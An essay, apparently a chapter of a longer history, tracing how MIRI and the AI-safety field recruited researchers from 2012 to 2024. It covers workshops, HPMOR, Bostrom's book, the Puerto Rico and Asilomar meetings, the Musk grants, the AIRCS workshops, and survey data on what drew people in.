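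If P(G) were below 1/2, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, which is what G states, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 1/2, P would assign probability 1 to G being false, so P(G) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) must equal exactly 1/2. This value causes no contradiction because the rule covers only strict inequalities and doesn't require certainty about the exact value. An AI could therefore have nearly accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, which it would need to revise itself.

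Another problem was how an AI that acts only when it can prove that the action is safe could build a successor that follows the same rule. To trust the successor in general, the AI would have to prove that anything the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem rules this out, because a consistent system of this kind can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. The AI would have to check every conclusion itself or build a successor with a weaker system of proof. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

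MIRI held five more workshops in 2013. The first lasted three weeks and had 12 participants, and the others lasted a week each. Altogether they brought in 35 researchers. Fifteen had doctorates, including nine in mathematics and four in computer science, but only three held faculty positions. First-time participants gave a median rating of 8.5 out of 10 for how happy they were to have come. But nearly all the participants were under 30 with few publications, and the workshops led to less independent work than Muehlhauser had hoped. He concluded that MIRI needed more experienced people.

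The best-known recruits had all been in contact with LessWrong before their first workshop. Christiano was a research associate and evidently took part in the June 2012 discussion there. Benja Fallenstein, a mathematics student in Vienna, had published work on the site about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims one hasn't yet proved or refuted. The institute listed this work among the site's original research when it made Fallenstein a research associate in December 2012. Nate Soares learned much of the mathematics from the textbooks on MIRI's list and reviewed them on LessWrong as he read. Fallenstein and Soares both joined MIRI's staff in 2014.

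These cases don't show that the Sequences recruited any of the three. For Fallenstein and Soares, LessWrong was also a place where somebody without a doctorate could publish technical work that MIRI's staff would read, which may have mattered as much as the essays. The workshops were probably decisive in the last steps of recruitment, because they let MIRI watch people work before offering them a job. They also reached strangers, who made up about half of the promising applicants who attended.

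In October 2013, Karnofsky met Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to discuss whether these were the right people. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Muehlhauser said that technical work attracted the most intelligent people more easily than strategy did, and he hoped they would then think about strategy too. Steinhardt thought this was too simple, because people have different skills and mathematicians might not have the best ones for the job.

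Muehlhauser said that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". But MIRI was recruiting logicians because it wanted a different design, whose builders could prove things about its behavior from the start. Yudkowsky was pessimistic about adding safety to a finished system built some other way. The choice of recruits therefore depended on a technical judgment. Steinhardt and Amodei, who knew machine learning, had doubts about it, but mathematicians with no view on AI would have had little reason to question it.

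### MIRI reviews its outreach

Early in 2014, Muehlhauser reviewed the previous year in several parts. In the part on outreach, MIRI called outreach "direct" if it exposed people to its mission of controlling superintelligence, and "indirect" if it exposed them to other ideas, such as effective altruism or applied rationality, that might make the mission easier to understand later. Direct outreach consisted mostly of MIRI's website, talks, small events and popular writing. MIRI also counted the Summit as direct, even though most of its talks had little to do with AI risk. Approaches to particular researchers belonged to a separate part of the review, and the workshops were not outreach by these definitions.

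MIRI judged that indirect outreach had worked better. It had given talks on superintelligence at Stanford, Oxford, three technology companies and a conference on effective altruism. As far as MIRI knew, only the conference talk, whose audience already knew some of the background, had brought in donations. Conversations about superintelligence at networking events seemed to have had almost no value. When Muehlhauser saw someone do something useful for the first time, such as donating or doing research, he usually asked how they had first come across MIRI or its circle. The most common answer was now HPMOR, followed by the Sequences.

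MIRI had also given away more than 2,500 paperbacks of the first 17 chapters of HPMOR. The paperback stopped in the middle of chapter 17, and that chapter got unusually many visits online, so Muehlhauser guessed that between 100 and 400 people a month were going to the website to continue the story. The visits show only that people wanted to know what happened next in the story.

The evidence from first contacts is better, because Muehlhauser asked about people who had done something. But he didn't report how many there were or separate researchers from donors, and a person's first contact may not be what persuaded them. The comparison with the talks was also uneven, because by his own rough count they had reached about 195 people, most of them within the past year, while the novel had been online since 2010. With enough readers, the novel could be the most common first contact even if only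 a very small share of them did anything useful. If it had 200,000 readers and one in 10,000 did something useful, that would be 20 people, and the talks would have matched it only if about one listener in ten had done the same.

HPMOR was Yudkowsky's private project, but MIRI kept paying him while he took time off to write it. At his 2011 salary of $80,000, a month of writing cost MIRI about $6,700, more than a small research workshop cost.

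Muehlhauser attributed the result to the different audiences each method attracted. In the institute's early years, Yudkowsky had made the case about AI directly and attracted people interested in future technology, who often answered his arguments with loose associations. The Sequences and HPMOR attracted people who wanted to reason better, and in MIRI's experience they were more likely to do something useful once they heard the case. This explanation is plausible, but the people making the comparison had written the essays or admired them.

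For 2014, MIRI therefore planned to cut direct outreach further and do more of the indirect kind. Yudkowsky would have more time for HPMOR, and MIRI would distribute more paperbacks and publish the Sequences as an e-book. So the turn to mathematics did not end indirect recruitment. MIRI gave up the conference and most of its public speaking, but kept the novel and the essays, and used the workshops to find researchers among the people they attracted as well as among strangers. (It would return to warning the general public in the 2020s.)

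The review next covered writing for researchers. MIRI had published 16 interviews with experts in the second half of 2013, partly to build relationships with people who might one day contribute. Each interview took a few hours of staff time, compared with 10 to 60 hours for a long analysis. Experienced professors were not yet asking MIRI which papers they could write, but many graduate students were, so MIRI planned to publish short descriptions of suitable projects.

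Muehlhauser admitted that MIRI had no quantitative way to tell how well this writing worked, and suggested surveying some of the people it hoped to influence. In the earlier part on outreach, he had said that MIRI was gathering much more information about the effects of its direct and indirect efforts, which he expected to take several months and thought might overturn his conclusions. The later parts, on research, don't include the results. MIRI made its plans for 2014 without them, and it is unclear whether it ever published them.

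## Books, academic conferences and workshops, 2014 to 2020

In July 2014, a few months after MIRI finished reviewing its outreach, Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* by Nick Bostrom, the director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Six months later, some of the best-known AI researchers spent a long weekend in Puerto Rico discussing the future of AI, including whether machines might escape human control.

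### *Superintelligence*

Readers of the Sequences already knew much of Bostrom's argument. He held that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, much as Yudkowsky had argued using the idea of a space of possible minds. He also discussed coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for what a Friendly AI should aim at, which he credited to Yudkowsky. But Bostrom had published on superintelligence before the Singularity Institute existed, and the two men had written a paper together on the ethics of AI, so it is hard to say exactly how much each influenced the other.

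Bostrom also found a more neutral way to state the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson about how fast a machine might improve:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Suppose the AI does most of the work on itself, so that the effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I, like money at compound interest. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, the growth rate is proportional to I², and intelligence becomes infinite within a finite time under the formula, though in practice some physical limit would stop the growth first. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, intelligence grows at a constant rate. A reader who agreed with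 Hanson could accept the formula and still argue that recalcitrance would be high for any single team.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reached people whom the Sequences had not, because it was a single volume from an academic press that a professor could cite or lend to a colleague without first explaining who Yudkowsky was. Bostrom also hedged a great deal, and warned in the preface that many of his points were probably wrong. The book became a bestseller, and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter in August 2014.

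Musk may have been worried already. He had invested in DeepMind, whose founders took the danger seriously, before Google bought the company. MIRI had also noticed growing interest in 2014, though in its *2015 in review* (2016) it attributed much of the growth that followed to the response to Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico meeting. MIRI also ran a reading group on the book. Respondents to later surveys named Bostrom's writing among their influences, but sales alone cannot show how many readers changed careers.

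### A closed meeting in Puerto Rico

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, started the Future of Life Institute in 2014 with Jaan Tallinn and three others. From January 2 to 5, 2015, it brought about 80 people to San Juan, according to *2015*, the institute's review of its year (Conn, 2015). The meeting was by invitation, unlike the later Singularity Summits, which had sold tickets to anyone. The institute announced it only after it was over, as noted in the LessWrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI*. The organizers barred journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, so professors could admit to worrying about superintelligence without being quoted in the press.

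The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the scientific organizing committee. They included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig of Google, who wrote the standard AI textbook, as well as Microsoft's Eric Horvitz and all three founders of DeepMind. Nobody from MIRI was on the committee. Yudkowsky, Soares, Muehlhauser and Christiano attended, and the organizers put Yudkowsky on a panel.

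The program had four main sessions of about three hours each, on the economy, how and when people might create human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion. Both full days also included more than two hours after lunch for discussions on the beach. The mix of topics was a little like that of the Summits, but one of the main sessions was about the danger from AI, and many people in the audience could do the research themselves.

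By the end, almost everyone there had signed an open letter calling for research to make AI more robust and beneficial, and thousands more people signed later. The letter endorsed a list of research priorities that prominently cited MIRI's work. But its request was so modest that a researcher who wanted reliable self-driving cars could sign it without believing that AI might kill everyone.

### What changed the participants' minds

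Conn wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, but the signatures are weak evidence that the meeting won over skeptics. Two prominent signatories, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, do not appear in the group photograph. LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory, later became one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI threatens humanity. Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks, has said that he began to take the threat seriously only in 2023.

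Several of the most important participants had been interested in the subject for years. Horvitz and Selman had led a panel on the long-term future of AI for the field's main American society in 2008 and 2009. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell recalls that in a 2013 talk he listed candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity and chose the arrival of superintelligent AI. In April 2014, three months before Bostrom's book appeared, Russell and three physicists, including Tegmark and Stephen Hawking, published an article warning people not to dismiss the danger of superintelligent AI.

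These people were already concerned before the Puerto Rico meeting. The meeting probably made it easier for them and others to act on that concern, because each could see that respected colleagues shared it. It was much better designed than the Summits to have this effect. The promise of confidentiality gave participants a reason not to repeat what others had told them, so the effect is hard to confirm.

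### Musk's ten million dollars

At the end of the conference, Musk announced that he would give $10 million for a research grant program. He was already an adviser to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Tallinn had co-founded and which helped organize the meeting. CSER (2015) expected most of his money to pay for technical AI research, and the rest for work in fields such as economics, law and ethics.

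The call for proposals drew about 300 applications requesting about $100 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI grant results* (2015). Reviewers invited roughly the top quarter to submit full proposals. On July 1, Tegmark announced 37 winning teams, about one in eight applicants, in *And the winners are…* (2015). The teams would share about $7 million over three years, an average of roughly $190,000 each. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of the total. This first round was worth more than four times what MIRI raised from all its donors in 2015.

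The grants recruited researchers directly, on a scale that MIRI could not have managed. Most applicants already had an employer, and they could take money to work on a safety problem without accepting the whole argument about superintelligence. The disadvantage was that a professor who had spent years proving that software works correctly could continue the same work and call it AI safety. A grant that only relabeled a project added no research, though students who joined the project might learn about AI safety and keep working on it.

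The grants did not lead many people to work on MIRI's own problems. When Soares was asked that June whether anyone else was working on Friendly AI, he replied that many people would soon be doing long-term safety research because of the grants. But he knew of nobody outside MIRI who was working toward a theory of highly reliable advanced agents. His expectations for the next five years ranged from "well that was a nice fad while it lasted" to billions of dollars for the field.

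### Asilomar, 2017

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute held a second invitational meeting, at the Asilomar conference grounds in California, with more than a hundred participants. The meeting produced 23 principles, whereas the first, in Puerto Rico, had produced a list of research problems. The organizers kept a principle only if at least 90% of the participants who responded supported it. One was to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because experts disagreed. Another was to plan against catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact.

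The threshold makes the result more informative than the 2015 letter, because the principles explicitly mentioned existential risk and a small minority could have blocked them. It is still weak evidence of persuasion, because the organizers chose whom to invite. Asilomar probably did less for recruitment than Puerto Rico, where researchers could apply for a grant within weeks of leaving. The Asilomar principles were guidelines for conduct and didn't come with jobs. In 2018 the institute awarded a second, smaller round of grants, about $2 million for ten projects.

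### Talks and articles for everyone else

The same ideas also reached a far larger public. In January 2015, Tim Urban published a two-part article on superintelligence on his blog, Wait But Why, illustrated with stick figures and based heavily on Bostrom's work. Urban invented an AI named Turry, built to write notes in convincing handwriting, that becomes extremely intelligent, kills everyone and goes on writing notes. Bostrom gave a TED talk that March. Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster who had been at the Puerto Rico meeting, gave another in 2016 and complained that people find it hard to feel appropriately frightened by the subject.

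Each of the two talks has had several million views, but view counts don't show how many viewers went on to work on AI safety. Either talk could have started more people toward the field than all the workshops together, or hardly anyone. A viewer who became curious in 2016 could find university research groups, grants and paid programs to apply to, most of which had not existed when the Summit recordings went online. The same talk was therefore probably more effective at recruiting researchers than it would have been ten years earlier.

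### The summer fellows

In July 2015, CFAR ran a three-week summer program for MIRI to make participants better at technical alignment research. MIRI also held six workshops that summer. Soares had said in June that MIRI was shorter on talent than on money, with only three people on its research team.

MIRI credited the summer 2015 events with two job offers, to Mihaly Barasz and Scott Garrabrant. Barasz had been at the November 2012 workshop, so the 2015 events can't have introduced him to MIRI. Garrabrant was finishing a doctorate in mathematics at UCLA, and MIRI (2015) called him one of the most impressive attendees of the fellows program. He joined MIRI that December, after also attending a workshop and doing paid research for it from outside. By 2018 he was leading one of MIRI's two main lines of research, so counting him as one hire greatly understates his value to MIRI.

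CFAR and MIRI ran the program again in later summers. In 2017, 50 people applied for 20 places, and in 2018 more than 170 applied for 30, according to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019). The 2018 program lasted two and a half weeks and focused more on mathematics than the 2017 program. At the end, the fellows published a burst of posts about alignment problems, which gave MIRI a sample of each person's work.

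MIRI also hosted nine research interns in 2018 for about $170,000. They stayed about two and a half months on average, so each cost roughly $7,600 a month. That was half the monthly cost of the whole visiting fellows program in early 2011. MIRI paid more because it was now competing with technology companies for engineers.

### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

At the end of 2017, MIRI set out to hire about ten research staff within two years. Its newest research involved building software, much of it in Haskell, a programming language popular with people who like mathematics. Programmers who could do this work were much easier to find than the "superhero mathematicians" of 2012. But MIRI had decided to keep its research private unless it had a reason to publish. It therefore had few results to show recruits, but it could invite them to spend several days with the staff.

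MIRI and CFAR started the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops (AIRCS) in February 2018. They held them at a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, California, for about 15 people at a time, and paid all expenses, including flights from anywhere in the world. About half of the curriculum covered reasoning and half covered alignment, including approaches that MIRI did not favor. They ran eight workshops in 2018 and, according to MIRI (2019), eight more the next year.

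Arthur, a rejected candidate, describes the selection process in detail in *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI*. He was a former postdoctoral researcher in logic who sometimes programmed, and he had found MIRI by reading HPMOR and then the Sequences. In February 2019, he saw Yudkowsky share a post by Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI recruiter, urging software engineers in effective altruism to apply. He took an online quiz, had two hour-long calls with a MIRI researcher and spent two days on a programming task, for which MIRI paid him well. He then flew to California for the workshop, still unsure what MIRI did.

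Classes there covered skills such as finding the real point of a disagreement, and participants practiced on their own problems. They also did circling, an exercise in which group members talk about what they are feeling at that moment. Arthur found it extremely awkward to be open about his feelings in front of people who were deciding whether to hire him. He also said he was not convinced the risk was as high as the staff believed, and he reports that one of them answered that his questions showed he didn't understand it. MIRI turned him down a few days after the workshop.

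Shlegeris replied that Arthur was a smart, good programmer but knew too little about AI safety to start immediately, and that inviting him had been a gamble. He agreed that combining a workshop with a job interview was awkward and wished he knew how to do it better. For a recruiter, the combination has an obvious advantage, because four days reveal more than an interview does. It is less good for the participants' reasoning, since anyone who wants a job has a motive to find the argument convincing. (Arthur argued anyway, which is to his credit.)

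The staff also worried about frightening people. In one class, Anna Salamon asked participants to list reasons thinking about AI risk might be a bad idea. She later said she usually avoids discussing the danger in detail unless the other person has shown interest, though she did not ask others to follow this rule.

By December 2019, MIRI had hired six AIRCS graduates, according to CFAR (2019). Twelve graduates had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, and CFAR thought the workshops had played a real part in nine of these cases. If the sixteen workshops had about 15 participants each, the twelve were 5% of roughly 240 participants, a high yield compared with what anyone could claim for a blog or conference. Three of the twelve had left those positions, two because their internships had ended, but CFAR expected more graduates to take such positions in later years, as had happened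 with similar programs.

The pandemic stopped the workshops early in 2020. They had been quite good at filling posts, but that December MIRI announced that the research it had been hiring programmers for had largely failed, and the workshops did not resume.

### Ties to the earlier community

The programs at MIRI and CFAR belonged to the earlier community. The academic route was more independent, but it had closer ties to that community than one would guess from the list of professors at the Puerto Rico meeting. Tegmark has said that CFAR was instrumental in founding the Future of Life Institute, and that four of the institute's five founders had been through CFAR's training. Tallinn, who credited Yudkowsky's writing with drawing him to the subject, helped pay for the meeting. Yudkowsky's ideas had also reached computer science students before Bostrom's book came out, through the 2009 edition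 of Russell and Norvig's textbook, which discussed his work on Friendly AI.

The grants reflect these ties too. Bostrom's institute and the Cambridge center received £1 million between them, or about $1.5 million at the time, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial* (2015). MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* lists $299,310 for MIRI itself and two smaller grants, worth about $264,000 together, on which it collaborated. Together, these grants come to roughly 30% of the $7 million. Another grant paid for a CFAR workshop for machine learning researchers in 2016. Daniel Dewey, who did much to help run the competition, then became Open Philanthropy's program officer for risks from advanced AI.

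Most of the money still went elsewhere, and the earlier community could not have given the meeting its authority. Soares claimed that MIRI had played "a pretty big role" in getting alignment onto the world stage. This is fair if he meant that MIRI had kept attention on the problem and worked on it when few others did. But MIRI had tried for more than a decade to interest established researchers, with little success, and they came in large numbers only when people like Russell and Horvitz invited them. In 2016, Russell founded a center for alignment research at Berkeley, which let doctoral students enter the field through an ordinary university department.

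By the end of 2019, CFAR counted 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, Bostrom's institute, Russell's center, and the alignment teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 had attended some kind of workshop with CFAR, which shows how closely the new institutions were connected to the old community. CFAR believed that workshops had played a real part in at least 15 of their careers, and this number is a better guide to recruitment. It admitted that neither it nor the participants could say with much confidence what would have happened otherwise. Its count also left out safety researchers at other universities and companies, where its influence was probably weaker.

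## What surveys say brought people in, 2009 to 2024

CFAR was judging its own workshops when it claimed to have played a real part in at least 15 careers. In autumn 2020, Open Philanthropy tried to compare those workshops with other things that might have drawn in the same kind of people, including Yudkowsky's writing, Bostrom's books and university clubs. It had paid for many of the programs it was comparing and wanted to know which to support.

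The comparison covered more than AI safety, because Open Philanthropy sought responses from people who did, or were considering, "longtermist priority work". In practice this mostly meant reducing the risks from advanced AI or pandemics, or building the communities concerned about those risks. The largest of those communities was effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do whatever helps others most. Its longtermist part gives priority to the far future.

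### The people who answered

Nobody could take the survey without an invitation. Eli Rose and Claire Zabel, who ran it, asked well-connected people in each field to recommend others whose careers looked unusually valuable. As a rough test, they told these advisers to imagine that someone would be magically barred from the field. The advisers should name the person only if they would give up a one-time donation of $150,000 to their second-favorite organization to prevent this. Rose and Zabel sent 242 invitations and got 217 replies, a remarkable response to a form that took about three hours. (Each respondent received $200, to keep or give to charity.)

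So few people declined that their absence matters much less than the absence of those who were never invited. Rose warned in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the data came mainly from success stories, since advisers would not have listed anyone whom these ideas had wholly repelled. Some of the advisers also worked at organizations that the respondents later rated.

*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports that 39% of respondents had a doctorate or were working toward one, 68% had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 61% had attended one of 15 top universities. MIRI had spent years looking for people like these, though many respondents worked on something other than AI.

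Timing is a bigger problem for studying early recruitment. Rose and Zabel wanted people whose promise had become clear since mid-2017, and the median respondent first heard of the ideas in 2015. Rose thought that most of the influences they described dated from 2015 to 2018. Yudkowsky had finished the Sequences in 2009, and the institute held its last Summit in 2012. People drawn in by the Sequences or the Summits at the time were probably well known to the advisers long before 2017, and so would not have been invited. The survey therefore provides almost no evidence about the Summits. It can show how the essays influenced a later generation, who found them as an archive and often had several other ways into the subject.

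### How ratings became scores

Rose and Zabel listed 34 organizations, written works, and places where people met online or in person, and asked respondents how each had affected their positive impact on the world. "Helped a lot" was worth 10 points, "helped" 3 and "slightly helped" 1. The three matching answers for harm were worth −10, −3 and −1. Respondents could use each of the two most extreme answers only three times.

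They could also tick more than one answer for the same influence, in which case Rose took the average. Someone who said that a blog had helped them but also slightly hindered them added

(3 − 1)/2 = 1 point,

the same as someone whom it had slightly helped. This rule hides mixed feelings. A person who ticked both "helped a lot" and "hindered a lot" would add (10 − 10)/2 = 0, like somebody who had never heard of the blog.

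Rose then calculated a second version of each score, using a weight for every respondent. The weight was a guess at how much good that person's whole career would do. One adviser proposed numbers for all 217 people after looking at their résumés and career plans, other advisers changed the ones they disagreed with, and Open Philanthropy averaged the results. Two people with a weight of 50 counted as much as one person with a weight of 100. An influence's weighted score was

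sum of (weight × rating) for that influence ÷ the same sum for all influences.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ann has a weight of 100 and Ben a weight of 10. An essay helped Ann slightly (1 point) and Ben a lot (10 points). A workshop helped Ann (3 points), but Ben never attended it. Without weights, the essay scores 11 and the workshop scores 3. With weights, the essay scores 1 × 100 + 10 × 10 = 200 and the workshop scores 3 × 100 = 300.

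Most respondents had weights below 100 and a few had much larger ones, so a few people could change the weighted results a good deal. OpenAI scored far better with weights than without, because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had helped them. But most things that had helped many respondents had also helped the highly weighted ones, and the main results hardly changed when Rose left out the 30% or so of respondents with the lowest weights.

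The points were one of four measures. In another, respondents picked the three items on the list that had helped them most. The other two came from a part of the form that respondents filled in before they saw the list. They wrote freely about anything that had made them likely to do more good than people with similar abilities and backgrounds, then chose the four most important factors. Rose counted how often each influence appeared among those choices and how many people had mentioned it anywhere in their free answers.

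### What respondents credited

Seven influences did well on most of the measures: 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice; the Centre for Effective Altruism; local and university EA groups; Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute; and the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. OpenAI, CFAR and LessWrong did as well as these on some measures and clearly worse on others.

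This is an impressive result for Yudkowsky, because respondents ranked his writing alongside whole organizations more than a decade after he finished the Sequences. Open Philanthropy asked them to rate his writing separately from LessWrong, so the site's lower position doesn't count against the essays. But the survey listed his works as a single item, so the ranking can't separate the effect of the essays from HPMOR's.

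The Centre for Effective Altruism got most of its points from its conferences. The Singularity Summits had been poor at turning audiences into researchers, and these later conferences may have done better because people usually arrived already interested in the work. In a separate 2019 poll, only 0.2% of respondents had first heard of EA at the movement's main conference, but around 10% said it had helped get them involved.

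Among the listed influences, organizations received 60–70% of the credit, written works 20–30%, and groups and forums 10–20%. These figures may understate written works' share of the credit for recruitment, because respondents were rating what had helped them do good, not just what had brought them into the field. An organization can help someone by paying a salary for five years, as OpenAI did for its employees. An essay has most of its effect earlier, when it interests and persuades the reader. An essay that persuaded someone to enter the field could easily get fewer points than the employer who hired them afterward.

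The list of 34 also left out individual people. The only measure that allowed a fair comparison was the respondents' four most important factors, where organizations got roughly 40% of the credit, direct contact with particular people 30%, written works 15%, and groups and forums 10%. Some individuals had apparently helped respondents as much as entire organizations had, by giving advice or introductions. This fits what Muehlhauser heard from mathematicians in 2012, that they cared about who was already on the team.

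These percentages cover only about 38% of the 867 important factors that respondents named, those that were organizations, written works, meeting places or particular people. Many of the others had nothing to do with EA or AI, such as a supportive family or an open-minded temperament. Written works therefore made up only about 6% of all the important factors named (15% of 38%).

No influence got more than 10% of the points, and the highest-scoring one got about 40 times as many as the lowest. Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few efforts were over 100 times as important as the rest, but they changed their minds when they saw these scores. They had not left any major influence off their list. The biggest omission was Tim Urban's blog, Wait But Why, which a few respondents called important.

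Rose classified ten of the 34 influences as rationalist or close to it. Respondents tended to dislike these more often than the others, and to say more often that these had hindered them, although a few of the ten had very good ratings.

### Answers that changed with the question

Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents saw its name on a list, but 13th or 15th when they wrote freely about what had helped them. Respondents knew that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of their field, was running the survey and could see who had written each answer. Some may have ranked it highly out of politeness, and others may have been crediting it for organizations it had funded. Rose advised readers to mostly ignore the high ranking.

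Local EA groups, by contrast, fell from first or tied for first in the free answers to fourth or seventh when people chose from the list. Rose also checked 50 respondents' answers in detail and found that about a fifth had contradicted themselves. They named an organization, work or forum among the most important factors in their lives, then left it out of their top three from the list in favor of something they hadn't named before.

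A list of options can lead respondents to answer an easier question, such as whether they like an organization, but it can also remind them of a book they read at 17 and had forgotten. Rose could not say which kind of answer was more accurate and recommended giving the four measures about equal weight.

The free answers are limited too, because very few people named the same thing. CFAR came fourth in the unweighted count of most important factors, although fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents listed it. Small decisions by Rose could therefore affect the count. For instance, when someone listed a workshop that MIRI and CFAR ran together, Rose gave each organization half the credit, as CFAR's Anna Salamon had recommended.

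### First contacts and Harry Potter

Rose also read each respondent's account of how they had first come across EA, rationalist writing or Bostrom's work. The most common route was a personal contact, such as a friend or partner, who played at least some part in 79 of the 217 cases (36%). No single person had introduced more than two respondents, so a few active recruiters can't explain the figure.

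It is hard to separate a friend's influence from a book's. If a friend casually recommended HPMOR, and the respondent loved it and went on to spend a lot of time on LessWrong, Open Philanthropy credited HPMOR. Rose reasoned that anyone could have made the recommendation, but no other book would have had the same effect. This is reasonable, but it means that some of the people who appear to have come in by reading were pointed to the book by a friend.

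Respondents first met the ideas at a median age of 20. On average they thought 16 would have been the best age, often because they would have chosen a different subject at university. That supports mailing HPMOR to teenagers, although adults who are happy with a decision tend to wish they had made it sooner. Rose also asked how to attract more people very similar to the respondents. Open Philanthropy reported that no single method stood out among the 126 replies.

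Somewhat more of these respondents had come in through LessWrong and HPMOR than in the EA Survey, a much larger poll that anyone connected with the movement can fill in. The EA Survey makes it possible to estimate how many people the novel introduced. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 2,137 people said where they had first heard of EA, and 9.6% of them, about 205 people, chose LessWrong. Of these, 58 added details, and 24% of the 58 mentioned HPMOR. If the rest were like them, the novel's share of all first contacts was

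0.24 × 9.6% ≈ 2.3%,

or about 49 people. That is a small share of a movement, but a large number of people for one piece of fan fiction. The estimate rests on only 14 comments, though, and many people in EA work on global poverty or animal welfare. It also misses anyone who went from HPMOR into AI safety without having much to do with EA.

LessWrong also brought people together in person. In the same comments, 14% mentioned an event they had attended, and another 14% mentioned a local group.

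### LessWrong's shrinking share

LessWrong has surveyed its own members for longer than anyone has surveyed effective altruists. *2023 Survey Results* (2024) lists how many people answered each of the site's censuses, including 166 in 2009, 1,090 in 2011, 3,083 in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 558 in 2023. These numbers are a poor guide to how many people used the site because they depend heavily on how much each census was advertised. The organizer of the 2023 census tested this by advertising it in one place at a time and tracking how many replies arrived over the next day or two.

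Several of the censuses asked members how they had found LessWrong, and HPMOR was a common answer. Muehlhauser got similar answers when he asked MIRI's new donors and helpers the same question. But the censuses can show only how current members found the site, not whether they went on to do anything about AI, which would require following them afterward.

The EA Surveys at least cover people who took a further step, though the earliest one probably exaggerates LessWrong's importance. Its organizers recruited respondents partly by posting on the site in 2014, which brought in a disproportionate number of its readers. MIRI was the fourth most popular charity among respondents. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* could avoid some of this problem by asking everyone when they had joined. LessWrong accounted for a very large share of the people who had first heard of EA by about 2015, and a declining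 share after that. Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, began to bring in more people at about the same time, so some readers may have followed him there from LessWrong.

In 2019, LessWrong was still tied with 80,000 Hours for second place among all respondents, behind personal contacts at 14%. But among people who had joined in 2018 or 2019, 80,000 Hours was the largest source at 17%, ahead of personal contacts at 15%. In Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022*, personal contacts had risen to 22.6% and 80,000 Hours to 13.5%, while LessWrong had declined further. HPMOR was still the most frequently named book after those by Singer and the philosopher William MacAskill.

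Readers of the 2022 results suggested several explanations. LessWrong might have become worse at bringing people into EA or run out of easy converts, and other channels might have grown. One reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy had spent at least $211 million building the longtermist part of the movement, and that 80,000 Hours had spent $2.6 million on marketing in 2022 alone. That reader also suspected that people from LessWrong now spent less time in the places where the survey was advertised.

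LessWrong was introducing a smaller share of people to effective altruism even as its own readership grew. *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal from Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity that runs LessWrong, reports that most measures of activity on the site grew four- or fivefold between 2017 and 2024. Those readers could still have been entering AI safety, because LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, published a great deal of alignment research. The EA Surveys would have missed anyone who took that route and never thought of themselves as an effective altruist.

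People who came from LessWrong were about as likely as others to be deeply involved in EA, but much less likely to be women. In the 2019 survey, women made up 15% of those who had first heard of EA from LessWrong, compared with 43% of those who had heard of it from someone they knew. In LessWrong's 2016 census, 16% of respondents were women, so the people who came to EA from the site had roughly the same gender mix as its users. Even without everyone who had come through LessWrong, Slate Star Codex or a podcast, women would have made up only 31% of the movement.

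In 2024, the survey's researchers looked at whether people had first heard of EA through deliberate outreach, such as an advertisement, and found that 31.2% had. Another 24% had independently found something effective altruists had published, such as a book or an article. The remaining 44.8% had heard of EA in some other way. By this count, nearly a quarter of the movement was still discovering EA through material people found for themselves, which by then included the Sequences and HPMOR, although most of it was now by other people.

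### What a recruit cost

A program that ranks lower can be a better use of money if it costs less. Lightcone's appeal cites figures from Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey for the cost per weighted point: $46 for LessWrong since 2017, $88 for 80,000 Hours and $273 for CFAR. SPARC, the summer program for mathematically gifted teenagers, had the lowest cost at $9, but only because its staff were mostly volunteers.

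LessWrong has the same advantage, since its members write the posts for free. These figures are also averages. Extra money might improve the site's software or pay for a moderator, but it would not produce proportionally more good posts, so the next point would probably cost much more than $46.

Open Philanthropy ran a second survey in 2023, which about 350 people answered. They again rated a long list of influences, and then chose the four that had mattered most to them. Lightcone Infrastructure published some of the totals, rounded to the nearest five:

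| Influence | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 125 |
| University groups | 90 |
| EA conferences | 70 |
| Open Philanthropy | 60 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 45 |
| LessWrong, apart from his writing | 40 |

Roughly one respondent in eight put Yudkowsky's writing in their top four, about 14 years after he finished the Sequences and eight years after he finished HPMOR. This is probably the best single measure of how well his work lasted, though Open Philanthropy chose whom to survey.

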